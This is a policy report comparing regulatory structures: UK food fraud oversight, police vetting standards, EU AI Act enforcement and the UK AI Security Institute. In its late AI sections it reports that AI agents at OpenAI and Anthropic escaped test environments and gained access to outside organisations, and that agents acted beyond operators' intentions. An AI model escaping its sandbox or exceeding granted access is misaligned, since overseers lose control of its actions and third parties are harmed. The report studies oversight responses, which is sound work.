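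More money alone would not have caught the horsemeat, because extra samples help only if someone tests them for horse. The cuts posed a greater risk to the response, because laboratories had to handle a sudden rush of samples, though the government said they had enough capacity. A quarter of public spending on food checks went on slaughterhouses, meat-cutting plants and farms, and European law gave Britain little freedom to move that money to processed food, where the fraud took place.

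The British food industry did a great deal of its own testing. Companies had to tell officials when they found unsafe food but not when they found food that wasn't what its label claimed, so neither Defra nor the Food Standards Agency knew how much private testing there was or what it showed. Canada had the same gap in 2008, when inspectors at Maple Leaf couldn't see the company's test results for equipment. Either country could have closed the gap with a duty to report, as the CFIA showed in 2009, without merging or splitting its regulators.

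The auditors did not find that Defra had been lenient with the food industry, so there is little sign that returning responsibility for some of the rules to a farming department made the scandal worse.

### The Elliott Review

In June 2013 the health and environment secretaries asked Chris Elliott, a food scientist at Queen's University Belfast, to review the safety and honesty of food supply chains. Defra (2013) published his interim report that December, and the final report followed in 2014. Elliott was mainly concerned with crime. Inspectors who look for dirty kitchens and careless labelling are badly prepared for people who forge documents. He told the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that the risk of fraud rises with each step in the supply chain and with the amount of processing. He recommended a specialist food crime unit, more unannounced audits and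 a safe way for companies to share information about fraud.

The government accepted the recommendations and put the National Food Crime Unit inside the Food Standards Agency. This brought information about fraud together but left the rules on composition with Defra. The consumer group Which? had asked for those rules to go back to the agency, according to Food Manufacture's *Horsemeat* (2013), and the National Audit Office had asked the government to reconsider the division or explain clearly how the departments would work together. The government kept the division, and Defra was still responsible for composition and labelling when the auditors returned to the subject in a report summarised in IFST's *National Audit Office publishes report ‘Ensuring food safety and standards’*.

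The 2010 changes in England prompted Scottish ministers to consider setting up their own regulator. Unlike England, Scotland put food safety, labelling and nutrition under one body, Food Standards Scotland, in April 2015. Scottish and English shops buy from many of the same suppliers, so a future food fraud could show whether the Scottish arrangement allows a faster response.

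## Police in England and Wales

England and Wales have 43 local police forces, each under a chief constable, and three national bodies oversee their standards. The College of Policing writes professional standards. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS, or the Inspectorate) inspects the forces. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) investigates the most serious complaints and incidents. Unlike Canada's food inspectors, who wrote the manual they enforced, the Inspectorate has no formal role in writing police standards, though in practice it writes quite a few.

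### What each body can compel

The College took over most national standard-setting in 2012. For vetting, the background checks on recruits and serving officers, it drafts a Code of Practice, which the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing, must authorise. Chief constables have to "have regard" to the Code. The Home Office takes this to mean that they should follow it unless they have a good reason not to, according to *Is the police vetting code of practice legally binding?* by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. The College also writes guidance called Authorised Professional Practice. The vetting guidance is 240 pages long, compared with the Code's 18, and no law requires chief constables to follow or even consider it. The Inspectorate told Full Fact that forces are fairly consistent in applying the Code but not in applying the guidance.

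The Crown appoints inspectors on the Home Secretary's advice, and they are neither civil servants nor police officers, according to HMICFRS's *Who we are*. They can publish what they find, but forces don't have to act on it, even when public safety is at risk. The elected official who oversees a force must reply to a report within 56 days, but the College of Policing has no duty to reply.

The IOPC has the strongest powers, but they mostly concern individuals. It can investigate an officer, send evidence to prosecutors and direct a force to hold a disciplinary hearing, though a separate panel decides the outcome. If its investigators find a weakness in national standards, they can only recommend a change.

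The comparison with banks or food companies is limited because police forces are public bodies. A fine would take money from the people the force serves, and no regulator can close a force and leave its area without police. Forces also have no profits to protect, so pressure to relax standards is more likely to come from the government, which funds the police and has its own targets to meet.

### Grading without a national standard

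The Inspectorate regularly inspects every force's effectiveness, efficiency and legitimacy in a programme known as PEEL. It writes the questions, decides what a good answer looks like and publishes grades. Inspectors use the College's guidance, but they also grade forces on matters that no national standard covers.

One of these is how fast officers reach an emergency. Inspectors often had to judge a force by the target it had set itself, so a force with an ambitious target could look worse than a slower force with an easy one. In July 2023 the Inspectorate recommended that chief constables agree on a national standard. The Home Office's *From local to national* (2026), a white paper on police reform, reports that the latest inspections faulted 30 of the 43 forces on attendance times. Ministers now intend to set the standard themselves. Under their plan, forces should reach 90% of the most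 serious incidents within 15 minutes in urban areas and 20 in rural ones. Like the European Central Bank's timetable for bad loans, the inspectors' expectation was a de facto rule that came before a formal one.

### The 2022 vetting inspection

In March 2021 a serving Metropolitan Police officer abducted, raped and murdered Sarah Everard. That October the Home Secretary asked the Inspectorate to examine how forces vet officers and deal with misogynistic and predatory behaviour.

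For HMICFRS's *An inspection of vetting, misconduct, and misogyny in the police service* (2022), a team that included vetting specialists from police forces reviewed 725 files of people whom forces had cleared in the previous three years despite a criminal offence or some other concern. The team disagreed with the decision in 68 cases. In another 63, it might have agreed if the force had explained its reasoning better or considered how to limit the risk. These 131 questionable decisions made up 18% of the files. The share among all recruits is almost certainly much lower, because the inspectors had asked forces for worrying cases. But some of the decisions were alarming, with forces clearing people who had criminal records or relatives in organised crime, often without recording any sensible reason.

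The forces were responsible for many of these failures, but the inspectors also found that many parts of the College's guidance needed strengthening. The guidance told forces to review an officer's clearance after a written warning but didn't mention demotion, which is a more serious penalty. It gave no instructions for panels that hear vetting appeals, and two forces had designed their own, which worked differently. Inspectors found several examples of these panels overturning sound decisions. The guidance let ordinary officers go ten years between full checks, and officers in sensitive posts seven. The inspectors wanted both intervals shortened substantially, and gave the College until October 31, 2023 to make most of its changes.

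The inspectors sometimes set the standard themselves. They found no nationally agreed definition of misogynistic and predatory behaviour, so they wrote one and reviewed 236 complaint and misconduct cases that fitted it. They found shortcomings in 46 of the investigations. They also thought a force should review an officer's clearance if another force refused to clear that officer for a transfer, which the College's guidance did not require. A chief constable could therefore have followed the guidance exactly and still been criticised. In these cases a force could satisfy both bodies, because the inspectors asked for more than the College did. That would have been much harder if their requirements had contradicted each other.

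The inspectors also suspected that recruitment targets had made some forces too willing to take risks. The government was then funding a rapid increase in officer numbers and had given each force an annual target. The Home Office was therefore pressing forces to hire quickly while its minister was responsible for authorising the code on whom they should reject. This is the closest policing comes to the conflict between promotion and regulation at the Atomic Energy Commission.

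### What changed and when

Andy Marsh, then chief executive of the College of Policing, welcomed the inspectors' findings and promised to "act quickly" to turn them into practical guidance.

| Change | Who made it | Date | Full months after the 2022 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter Vetting Code of Practice | College, with the Home Secretary's approval | July 2023 | 8 |
| Rewritten vetting guidance | College | December 2024 | 25 |
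| Legal requirement for officers to hold vetting clearance | Home Secretary, by regulation | May 2025 | 30 |
| The same recruitment process in every force | Home Secretary, by regulation | March 2026 | 40 |
| Automatic bars to vetting clearance | Home Secretary, by regulation | July 2026 | 44 |

The Code changed fastest. The government's statement to Parliament, *College of Policing Codes of Practice* (Philp, 2023), attributes the revision to a request from the Home Secretary after the inspection. The College of Policing linked it to the conviction of David Carrick, a Metropolitan Police officer who had admitted dozens of rapes and other sexual offences. The request and the conviction probably both sped up the revision, and an 18-page code is also easier to rewrite than 240 pages of guidance.

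The College of Policing published its final vetting guidance more than a year after the inspectors' deadline. In January 2024 it was still inviting comments on a draft (College of Policing, *Police vetting guidance*, 2024). That month the government told Parliament that the police had submitted evidence of carrying out almost all of 28 recommendations from the inspection, and that the chief constables' programme to monitor them was closing (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The final text came out in December (College of Policing, *New vetting guidance published*, 2024). It requires an immediate review whenever a force learns something damaging about an officer, however long that officer has served.

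Some of the delay had a legitimate cause. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, considered suing over the draft. Police Professional's *PFEW seeking legal action against ‘unfair’ new vetting rules* reports its objections that the rules had no independent appeal and that officers might lose their clearance without learning the case against them. The Federation wanted government regulations instead of College guidance.

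The College of Policing's 2023 Code told forces to dismiss people who could not keep their vetting clearance, but in February 2025 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police could not lawfully remove a sergeant on that basis. The College had no power to give forces the legal authority they needed to follow the Code. Ministers created that authority by regulation in May 2025. They amended the regulations in July 2026 to add the automatic bars, as Capsticks' *Latest changes to Police Conduct and Vetting Regulations come into effect* (2026) explains. The regulations now prevail where they conflict with the Code, which will be updated "in due course", according to a note on the College's *Vetting Code of Practice*. Home Office guidance, *Withdrawal of police vetting clearance*, leaves most recruitment checks and routine renewals to the College.

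The three-way division led to both frank criticism and delay. As supporters of separation would expect, the Inspectorate published detailed criticism of the College's guidance and set it deadlines. The College, which didn't have to respond, took two years to finish. The criticism also came late, because the inspectors examined the guidance this closely only after a murder led a minister to order an inspection. In the IOPC's *Statement in response to HMICFRS report into vetting, misconduct and misogyny* (2022), its director general pointed out that the IOPC and its predecessor had raised some of the same concerns as far back as 2012.

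The delay was also short compared with those at some combined bodies. The American audit regulator, for example, took 21 years to replace its quality control standard. Some vetting failures also happened because forces did not follow existing guidance. HMICFRS found, for example, that some forces did not review an officer's clearance after a written warning, although this was in the guidance. A combined body with no power over chief constables would have had the same problem, so the lack of enforcement probably did at least as much damage as separating standard-setting from inspection.

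### The 2026 reform

In its January 2026 white paper, the government argued that too many national bodies oversee the police and that few have real power over chief constables, so that national programmes depend on voluntary agreement. The government plans to create a National Police Service that would absorb the whole College, along with the National Crime Agency, counter-terrorism policing and the chief constables' national council. The new service could set mandatory standards on professional practice, training and technology. Vetting standards would also become mandatory.

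The Inspectorate would stay separate and gain powers. The chief inspector could order a force to act if it had not dealt with a significant risk to public safety, but only with the Home Secretary's agreement. The College and other national bodies would have to respond to the Inspectorate's recommendations. The chief inspector would also chair a group that sorts forces into four levels of performance. Forces at the worst level would be legally bound to act on the Inspectorate's recommendations, so a standard devised by inspectors could become compulsory for them.

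The case for stronger powers is good. *Ignoring HMICFRS findings 'puts public at risk'* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that Andy Cooke, the outgoing chief inspector, warned in March that problems can grow into serious failures when forces are slow to act on inspectors' findings. The plan would make guidance binding on forces and require the rule-writer to answer the inspector, which addresses both weaknesses the vetting case exposed without merging the two bodies.

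Standard-setting would remain separate from inspection, but it would move into the National Police Service, which would itself be a police force. Its standard-setters would work under a National Police Commissioner whose officers would also investigate terrorism and organised crime. A commissioner might be reluctant to adopt a standard that made those investigations harder or made them look bad. The government promises to support the independence of standard-setting through the new service's governance and legal basis, but the white paper gives no details.

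Other objections concern the concentration of power. The APCC (2026), the association of elected police and crime commissioners, supports a national service but warned that the plan would place "unprecedented power in the hands of just two people", the Home Secretary and the new commissioner. Its members have an interest, since the government intends to abolish their jobs, but the Home Secretary would gain power under the plan, setting national targets and regaining the ability to remove a chief constable. In its *Policing White Paper*, the legal charity JUSTICE asks for safeguards against politicisation. The defence and security think tank RUSI raises a practical doubt in *Police Reform at a Glance*: several of the bodies due to merge are already stretched, and merging them doesn't add staff or money.

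Most of the plan needs an act of Parliament, and the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Home Affairs Committee on September 15 that officials were still drafting the bill (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The loudest opposition is to a different part of the reform, the merger of the 43 forces into a few large ones. Shaw (2026), in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform*, reports that 29 commissioners and two deputy mayors have asked the prime minister to stop the mergers, and that people believe he is lukewarm about them. For now, the College still sets standards. In November, Mahmood announced that the College would write a new standard on police impartiality, according to the Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026).

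Parliament has acted on a narrower recommendation. In 2023 inspectors found that people whom the National Crime Agency had dismissed, or was investigating, were joining police forces, because the national list of barred officers didn't cover the agency. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that the Act extends the system to the agency and three specialist forces, about three years after the inspectors precisely described the gap.

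The government has also moved the head of the rule-writing body to the inspectorate. Marsh, who had led the College since 2021, became the preferred candidate for chief inspector in July 2026 (Police Professional, *Sir Andy Marsh named as preferred candidate for HM Chief Inspector*, 2026). A parliamentary committee questioned him and judged him independent enough (Beyond the Vote, *1st Report*, 2026), and he has since taken the post. He knows better than most why the vetting guidance took so long. If his inspectors now find that the 2024 version is too weak, they will be criticising a document the College produced while he ran it.

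## AI under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office both sets standards and inspects for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It organised the writing of detailed guidance on what the makers of these models must do under the EU's 2024 AI Act, and it has enforced those duties since August 2, 2026. The Act also covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For those systems, private committees write the standards, companies mostly assess themselves, and officials in 27 countries inspect.

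### The Code of Practice

The European Parliament and the Council wrote the basic duties into the Act. Providers, the companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, have to document their models, explain them to businesses that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models also have to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale dangers such as help with major cyberattacks), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't define an adequate test or an acceptable level of risk.

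The Code of Practice fills in some of this detail. The AI Office recruited independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, and invited comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists four working groups, one for transparency and copyright and three for systemic risk. The experts published the final Code on July 10, 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate on August 1, a day before the duties took effect. The Commission had also issued guidelines in July on which companies and models the duties cover.

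The Code's safety provisions mostly cover how companies set their own limits. Each signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk, explains which levels it will accept and describes what it will do as a model approaches them. OpenAI can therefore count its own definition of Critical hacking ability towards compliance, and the AI Office judges whether OpenAI wrote that limit properly and kept to it.

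A provider can use the voluntary Code to show that it complies with the Act, but officials don't have to presume that it does. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by a formal act. The Regulation also made the Commission responsible for judging codes, which the AI Office and the Board used to do together. The Commission must now take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

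### From a question to a fine

If officials suspected that a model was much better at hacking than its provider had reported, they would probably start by talking to the company. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, and officials have held them with providers since 2025.

If talks fail, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. The demand must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*.

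Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a provider's model after consulting the Board. The office can do this to check compliance when the documents aren't enough to establish it, or to investigate a systemic risk. Outside experts can run the tests, and the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code.

Detailed rules on these tests came out less than two weeks before the powers began. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers it runs on and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the testers try. A provider that knew the test could prepare its model for it, much as KPMG used leaked inspection lists to prepare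 for inspections.

The Commission must consider whether an outside expert shares owners, managers or staff with the provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The evaluators who know these models best tend to have such contracts. Apollo Research and Transluce, for example, have agreed to work inside OpenAI. The rules don't automatically exclude evaluators with these contracts, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence.

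Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* reproduces the text of Article 93, which lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if the tests raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider instead offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

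A provider that ignores a request from the Commission or refuses access to its model can be fined under Article 101 (Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

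Enforcement could take years. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a case if it sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. Otherwise, the best guide to timing is the Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces against large online platforms. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's duties taking effect in 2023, but fined no one in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025.

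### What signing the Code changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

According to the guidelines that Christoph describes, providers that sign a code can expect more trust from the Commission, while others can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also consider commitments made in a code when it sets a fine (European Commission's *Article 101*).

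The "regulatory dividend" that the Royal Bank of Scotland received before it failed is an unfortunate precedent for lighter scrutiny of signatories. The AI Office should reduce its scrutiny only for providers that have kept the promise they made by signing the code. So far signing has given companies little protection, since two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, were among the first companies reported to have received formal requests.

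The Code also affects companies that didn't sign it. Meta can meet its duties in its own way, but an official judging whether its approach is good enough needs something to compare it with, and the Code is the obvious choice. The Code is becoming a de facto rule, much as the European Central Bank's timetable for bad loans did. The Commission has a stronger legal basis than the ECB had, because the Act provides for codes and guidelines.

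### High-risk systems

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it has a listed use, such as hiring, marking exams, deciding on credit or identifying people by their faces, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight, and make them accurate and secure.

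| Task | General-purpose models | Most high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties | Parliament and Council | Parliament and Council |
| Detailed expectations | Independent experts, organised by the AI Office | CEN and CENELEC, with the Commission as a fallback |
| Accepting the detail as good enough | Commission, advised by the AI Board | Commission |
| Checks before sale | The provider | The provider, or a notified body for some systems |
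| Checks after sale | AI Office | National authorities |
| Fines | Commission | National authorities |

CEN and CENELEC are private European standards organisations. Delegates from national standards bodies sit on their committees, and many of these delegates work for companies. The Commission asks the two organisations for standards, checks the results and publishes references to those it accepts. A provider that follows such a "harmonised" standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that officials treat its system as lawful unless they find evidence against it. Following the Code does not give this presumption. If CEN and CENELEC refuse the work, deliver late or produce something inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same effect as harmonised standards.

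Most providers of systems with a listed use assess their own systems before sale. Notified bodies, usually private testing companies, check some of the rest. Biometrics, such as facial recognition, is currently the only listed use for which the Act can require a notified body. Products that contain AI follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, so a medical device that already needs an outside assessor has its AI checked in the same process.

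Once an AI system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, test the system, order the company to withdraw it and impose fines. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the division of enforcement between national governments and the Commission a hybrid model.

Standards also help determine who inspects an AI system. A provider of a facial recognition system may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If neither exists, it must go to a notified body. The 2026 amendment sets a similar condition for products. A manufacturer that is allowed to avoid an outside assessor under the law covering its product can do so only if standards or specifications cover all the AI requirements. When CEN and CENELEC deliver standards late, inspectors have more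 work and no agreed standard to apply.

### Who may inspect

The independence rules for notified bodies are stricter than the rules American auditors faced before Enron. Under Article 31 of the Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help to design, market or use high-risk systems, or do consultancy work that conflicts with their independence. It must also take part in the European standards organisations, be represented in them, or at least keep up with the relevant standards. The Act therefore separates assessors from the companies they assess, but allows both to sit on the committees that write the standards.

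Involving assessors in writing standards could be useful, since an assessor who has struggled with a vague requirement is a good person to help rewrite it. But assessors may prefer standards that are easy to check or that require more assessment.

Each country has a notifying authority that approves and monitors its notified bodies, which inspect AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 28* bars this authority from selling assessments or consultancy. It also separates roles within the authority by requiring that different people examine an applicant and decide on its application.

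The Act's rules don't remove the main conflict of interest: a provider normally chooses and pays its own notified body. This arrangement has gone wrong in Europe with medical devices. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French firm that for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, unless it had evidence of a problem. The EU tightened its medical device rules that year, but companies still have some freedom to look for a lenient assessor.

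### What late standards did to the timetable

In 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and many governments were also slow to set up their national authorities. Parliament and the Council responded by moving the dates.

| Part of the Act | Date set in 2024 | Actual or new date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice ready | May 2, 2025 | July 10, 2025 | 10 weeks |
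| Power to fine providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | None |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The delay will have effects even after the new dates pass, because the duties don't apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet the requirements for that version, while a competitor that starts a month and a half later must meet them all. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, no matter when they first went on sale.

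Unlike the PCAOB, which began with the audit profession's standards, the EU had no existing rules to borrow. It could have applied the Act's general requirements without standards, but then providers would have had to guess what the requirements meant, and inspectors in 27 countries might have interpreted them differently.

The combined arrangement clearly moved faster here, though probably not just because it was combined. A small group of appointed experts wrote the Code for a few dozen companies, and it leaves much of the detail to those companies. CEN and CENELEC have to get national delegations to agree on requirements for thousands of products. The Commission had the power to write common specifications when the standards organisations fell behind, but this did little good because, according to the amendment's preamble, those specifications were late too.

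Legislators can act quickly when a rule needs no technical standard. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act over sexual images made with its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The July amendment banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, and the ban took effect on December 2.

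### What the 2026 amendment moved to the AI Office

The same amendment made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising two groups of AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. The first is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Grok inside X.

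If OpenAI sells a hiring tool built on one of its own models, the AI Office supervises the tool. If a start-up builds a similar tool on the same model, a national authority supervises the start-up while the AI Office supervises OpenAI's model. National authorities supervise most AI systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, banking and the courts, even when the same company made both the system and the model. Companies that merely use an AI system generally still answer to national authorities.

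For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Articles 91 to 93 don't let the AI Office enter a company's offices to investigate a model, although its access to the model itself can be very deep. The inspection of Chubu Electric's headquarters showed why this difference could matter. But many leading developers do most of their work in the United States, where the AI Office couldn't make such a visit anyway.

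The amendment also made the Commission responsible for assessing these systems before sale when the Act requires an outside assessor. Notified bodies still do the assessments on the Commission's behalf, and it can dismiss any that do them badly. The provider still pays. Taking the choice of assessor away from the provider would remove one of the weaknesses the PIP case exposed, and it would make sense to do the same for other high-risk systems.

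A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has four months to explain what it intends to do. Nobody has a similar right to an answer about a weakness in the Code.

### Staff, politics and promotion

In July 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to an official quoted by Soares. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, but Soares explains that these posts were only proposed and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The amendment requires "adequate resources" for the office, subject to the same budget procedure. Christoph notes that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

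The shortage is a good reason for a combined body, because splitting 72 people between two institutions would leave neither with enough. It also makes urgent cases likely to take people away from revising guidance. Some of these staff must now supervise finished systems as well as models. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, and suggested concentrating them on the few companies with the most capable models.

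About half the AI Office's staff work in other teams, on matters such as research, AI's uses in health and helping European companies adopt AI. The amendment also lets the AI Office run a "regulatory sandbox", where companies develop and test new systems under supervision, with priority for start-ups and smaller firms. The AI Office therefore combines regulation with promotion, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. The danger of combining them is smaller here as long as the main companies under supervision are American and the European Commission mostly wants to promote European ones. It would grow if the AI Office investigated a European company such as Mistral.

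Political pressure is a bigger risk. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, and the commissioners make the final decision on fines. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Moving the drafting of the Code to another institution would not reduce this risk, but an independent enforcement agency might.

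### The AI Office and its own Code

The AI Office, like any body that judges its own rules, may find it easier to blame a company than to fault a Code that the Commission called adequate. Independent experts wrote the Code, courts review the Commission's decisions and outside experts check its work, but these safeguards work much better against an AI Office that is too strict than against one that is too lenient.

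The Court of Justice can review any decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This is a stronger safeguard than American auditors have, because their first appeal goes to the PCAOB's own supervisor. But companies go to court when a regulator asks too much of them, and none will sue because the Code is too lenient. A member of the public who thought the Code too weak would have to show a direct and individual interest, which EU courts rarely accept.

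The best outside check is the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission had appointed by June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, publish their interests and mostly work in universities. A simple majority can issue a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert allows the Commission to demand information, test the model or request measures, and can lead it to classify the model as a systemic risk. The Panel can also request information itself if a third of its members approve.

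The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and an alert concerns a model, not the Code. But the Panel's remit includes evaluation methods, so its members could criticise the tests the Code accepts. Their criticism would have more influence if the Commission had to publish it and reply, as French law once required IRSN's nuclear experts to publish their opinions. This would provide most of the benefits of a separate inspectorate without dividing the AI Office's staff.

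On October 9, 2026, the Panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies lost control of their models, according to the European Commission.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Two incidents have given the AI Office its first big case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then announced that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

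OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews, cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of December 6, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

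So far the AI Office has followed the sequence in the Act, moving from voluntary cooperation to a formal demand for information. It made that demand about ten weeks after its powers began, which is quick for a team of its size.

The legal case is uncertain because the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Providers of the most advanced models must assess systemic risks, and a company can hardly do that properly if its own tests create some of those risks. The companies could also dispute whether the Commission can fine them for events before August 2, although the duties had already applied for a year.

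If a court accepts the exemption, inspection cannot close the gap, because the gap is in the Act. Closing it would require an amendment, so it helps that the enforcer is part of the Commission, which proposes EU laws. The latest amendment became law eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025.

If the exemption doesn't apply, the AI Office will have to decide whether OpenAI and Anthropic broke their commitments or had an accident despite keeping them. Unlike Chubu Electric, both companies disclosed what happened themselves, and both signed a Code that the Commission had approved. A decision that blames only the companies might be correct, but it would be more convincing if the Commission also published what it learned about the Code from the case, and if the next version included stronger commitments for companies that test dangerous models on internet-connected computers.

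## The UK AI Security Institute and private evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the world's most capable AI models, often before release, but it has to ask developers for access. It cannot set binding rules, stop a release or make a developer answer a question. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. Private evaluators, which have recently begun working inside AI companies, have no such powers either.

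### A tester inside the government

The British government set up AISI in November 2023, the month of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, AISI has evaluated more than 30 advanced models, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share models with it before deployment. In 2025 AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, AISI was the only body outside the United States that could judge the model's safety, and within a week it published a warning about the model's hacking ability.

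All this access is voluntary. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would make the companies' testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later AISI was still inside the department and relying on goodwill. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced new measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that they include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. But five weeks later Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI had no legal power to make companies share models and that its access was under threat.

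AISI has no duty to promote AI companies, but it belongs to a government that wants them to grow. In the written statement to Parliament *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), AI minister Narayan wanted Britain to seize the opportunity AI offers, and also reported that AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. Mixing promotion with safety does little harm while AISI only publishes findings, because companies don't need its approval. If Parliament let AISI delay a release, companies would have a reason to lobby the minister, and the arm's-length status that Kyle promised would matter much more.

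### A government test of OpenAI's limit

AISI's test of OpenAI's Astra models shows what a public inspector can do with a private rule. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company network. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from November 10 to 13, 2026. The model took a median of 15.4 hours to break in, at a cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

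The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result was still a large jump. AISI notes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that a model first completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

Tests also become outdated quickly. Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. If the trend holds, models will be able to complete tasks at least twice as long by the end of a five-month test development period as they could at the start.

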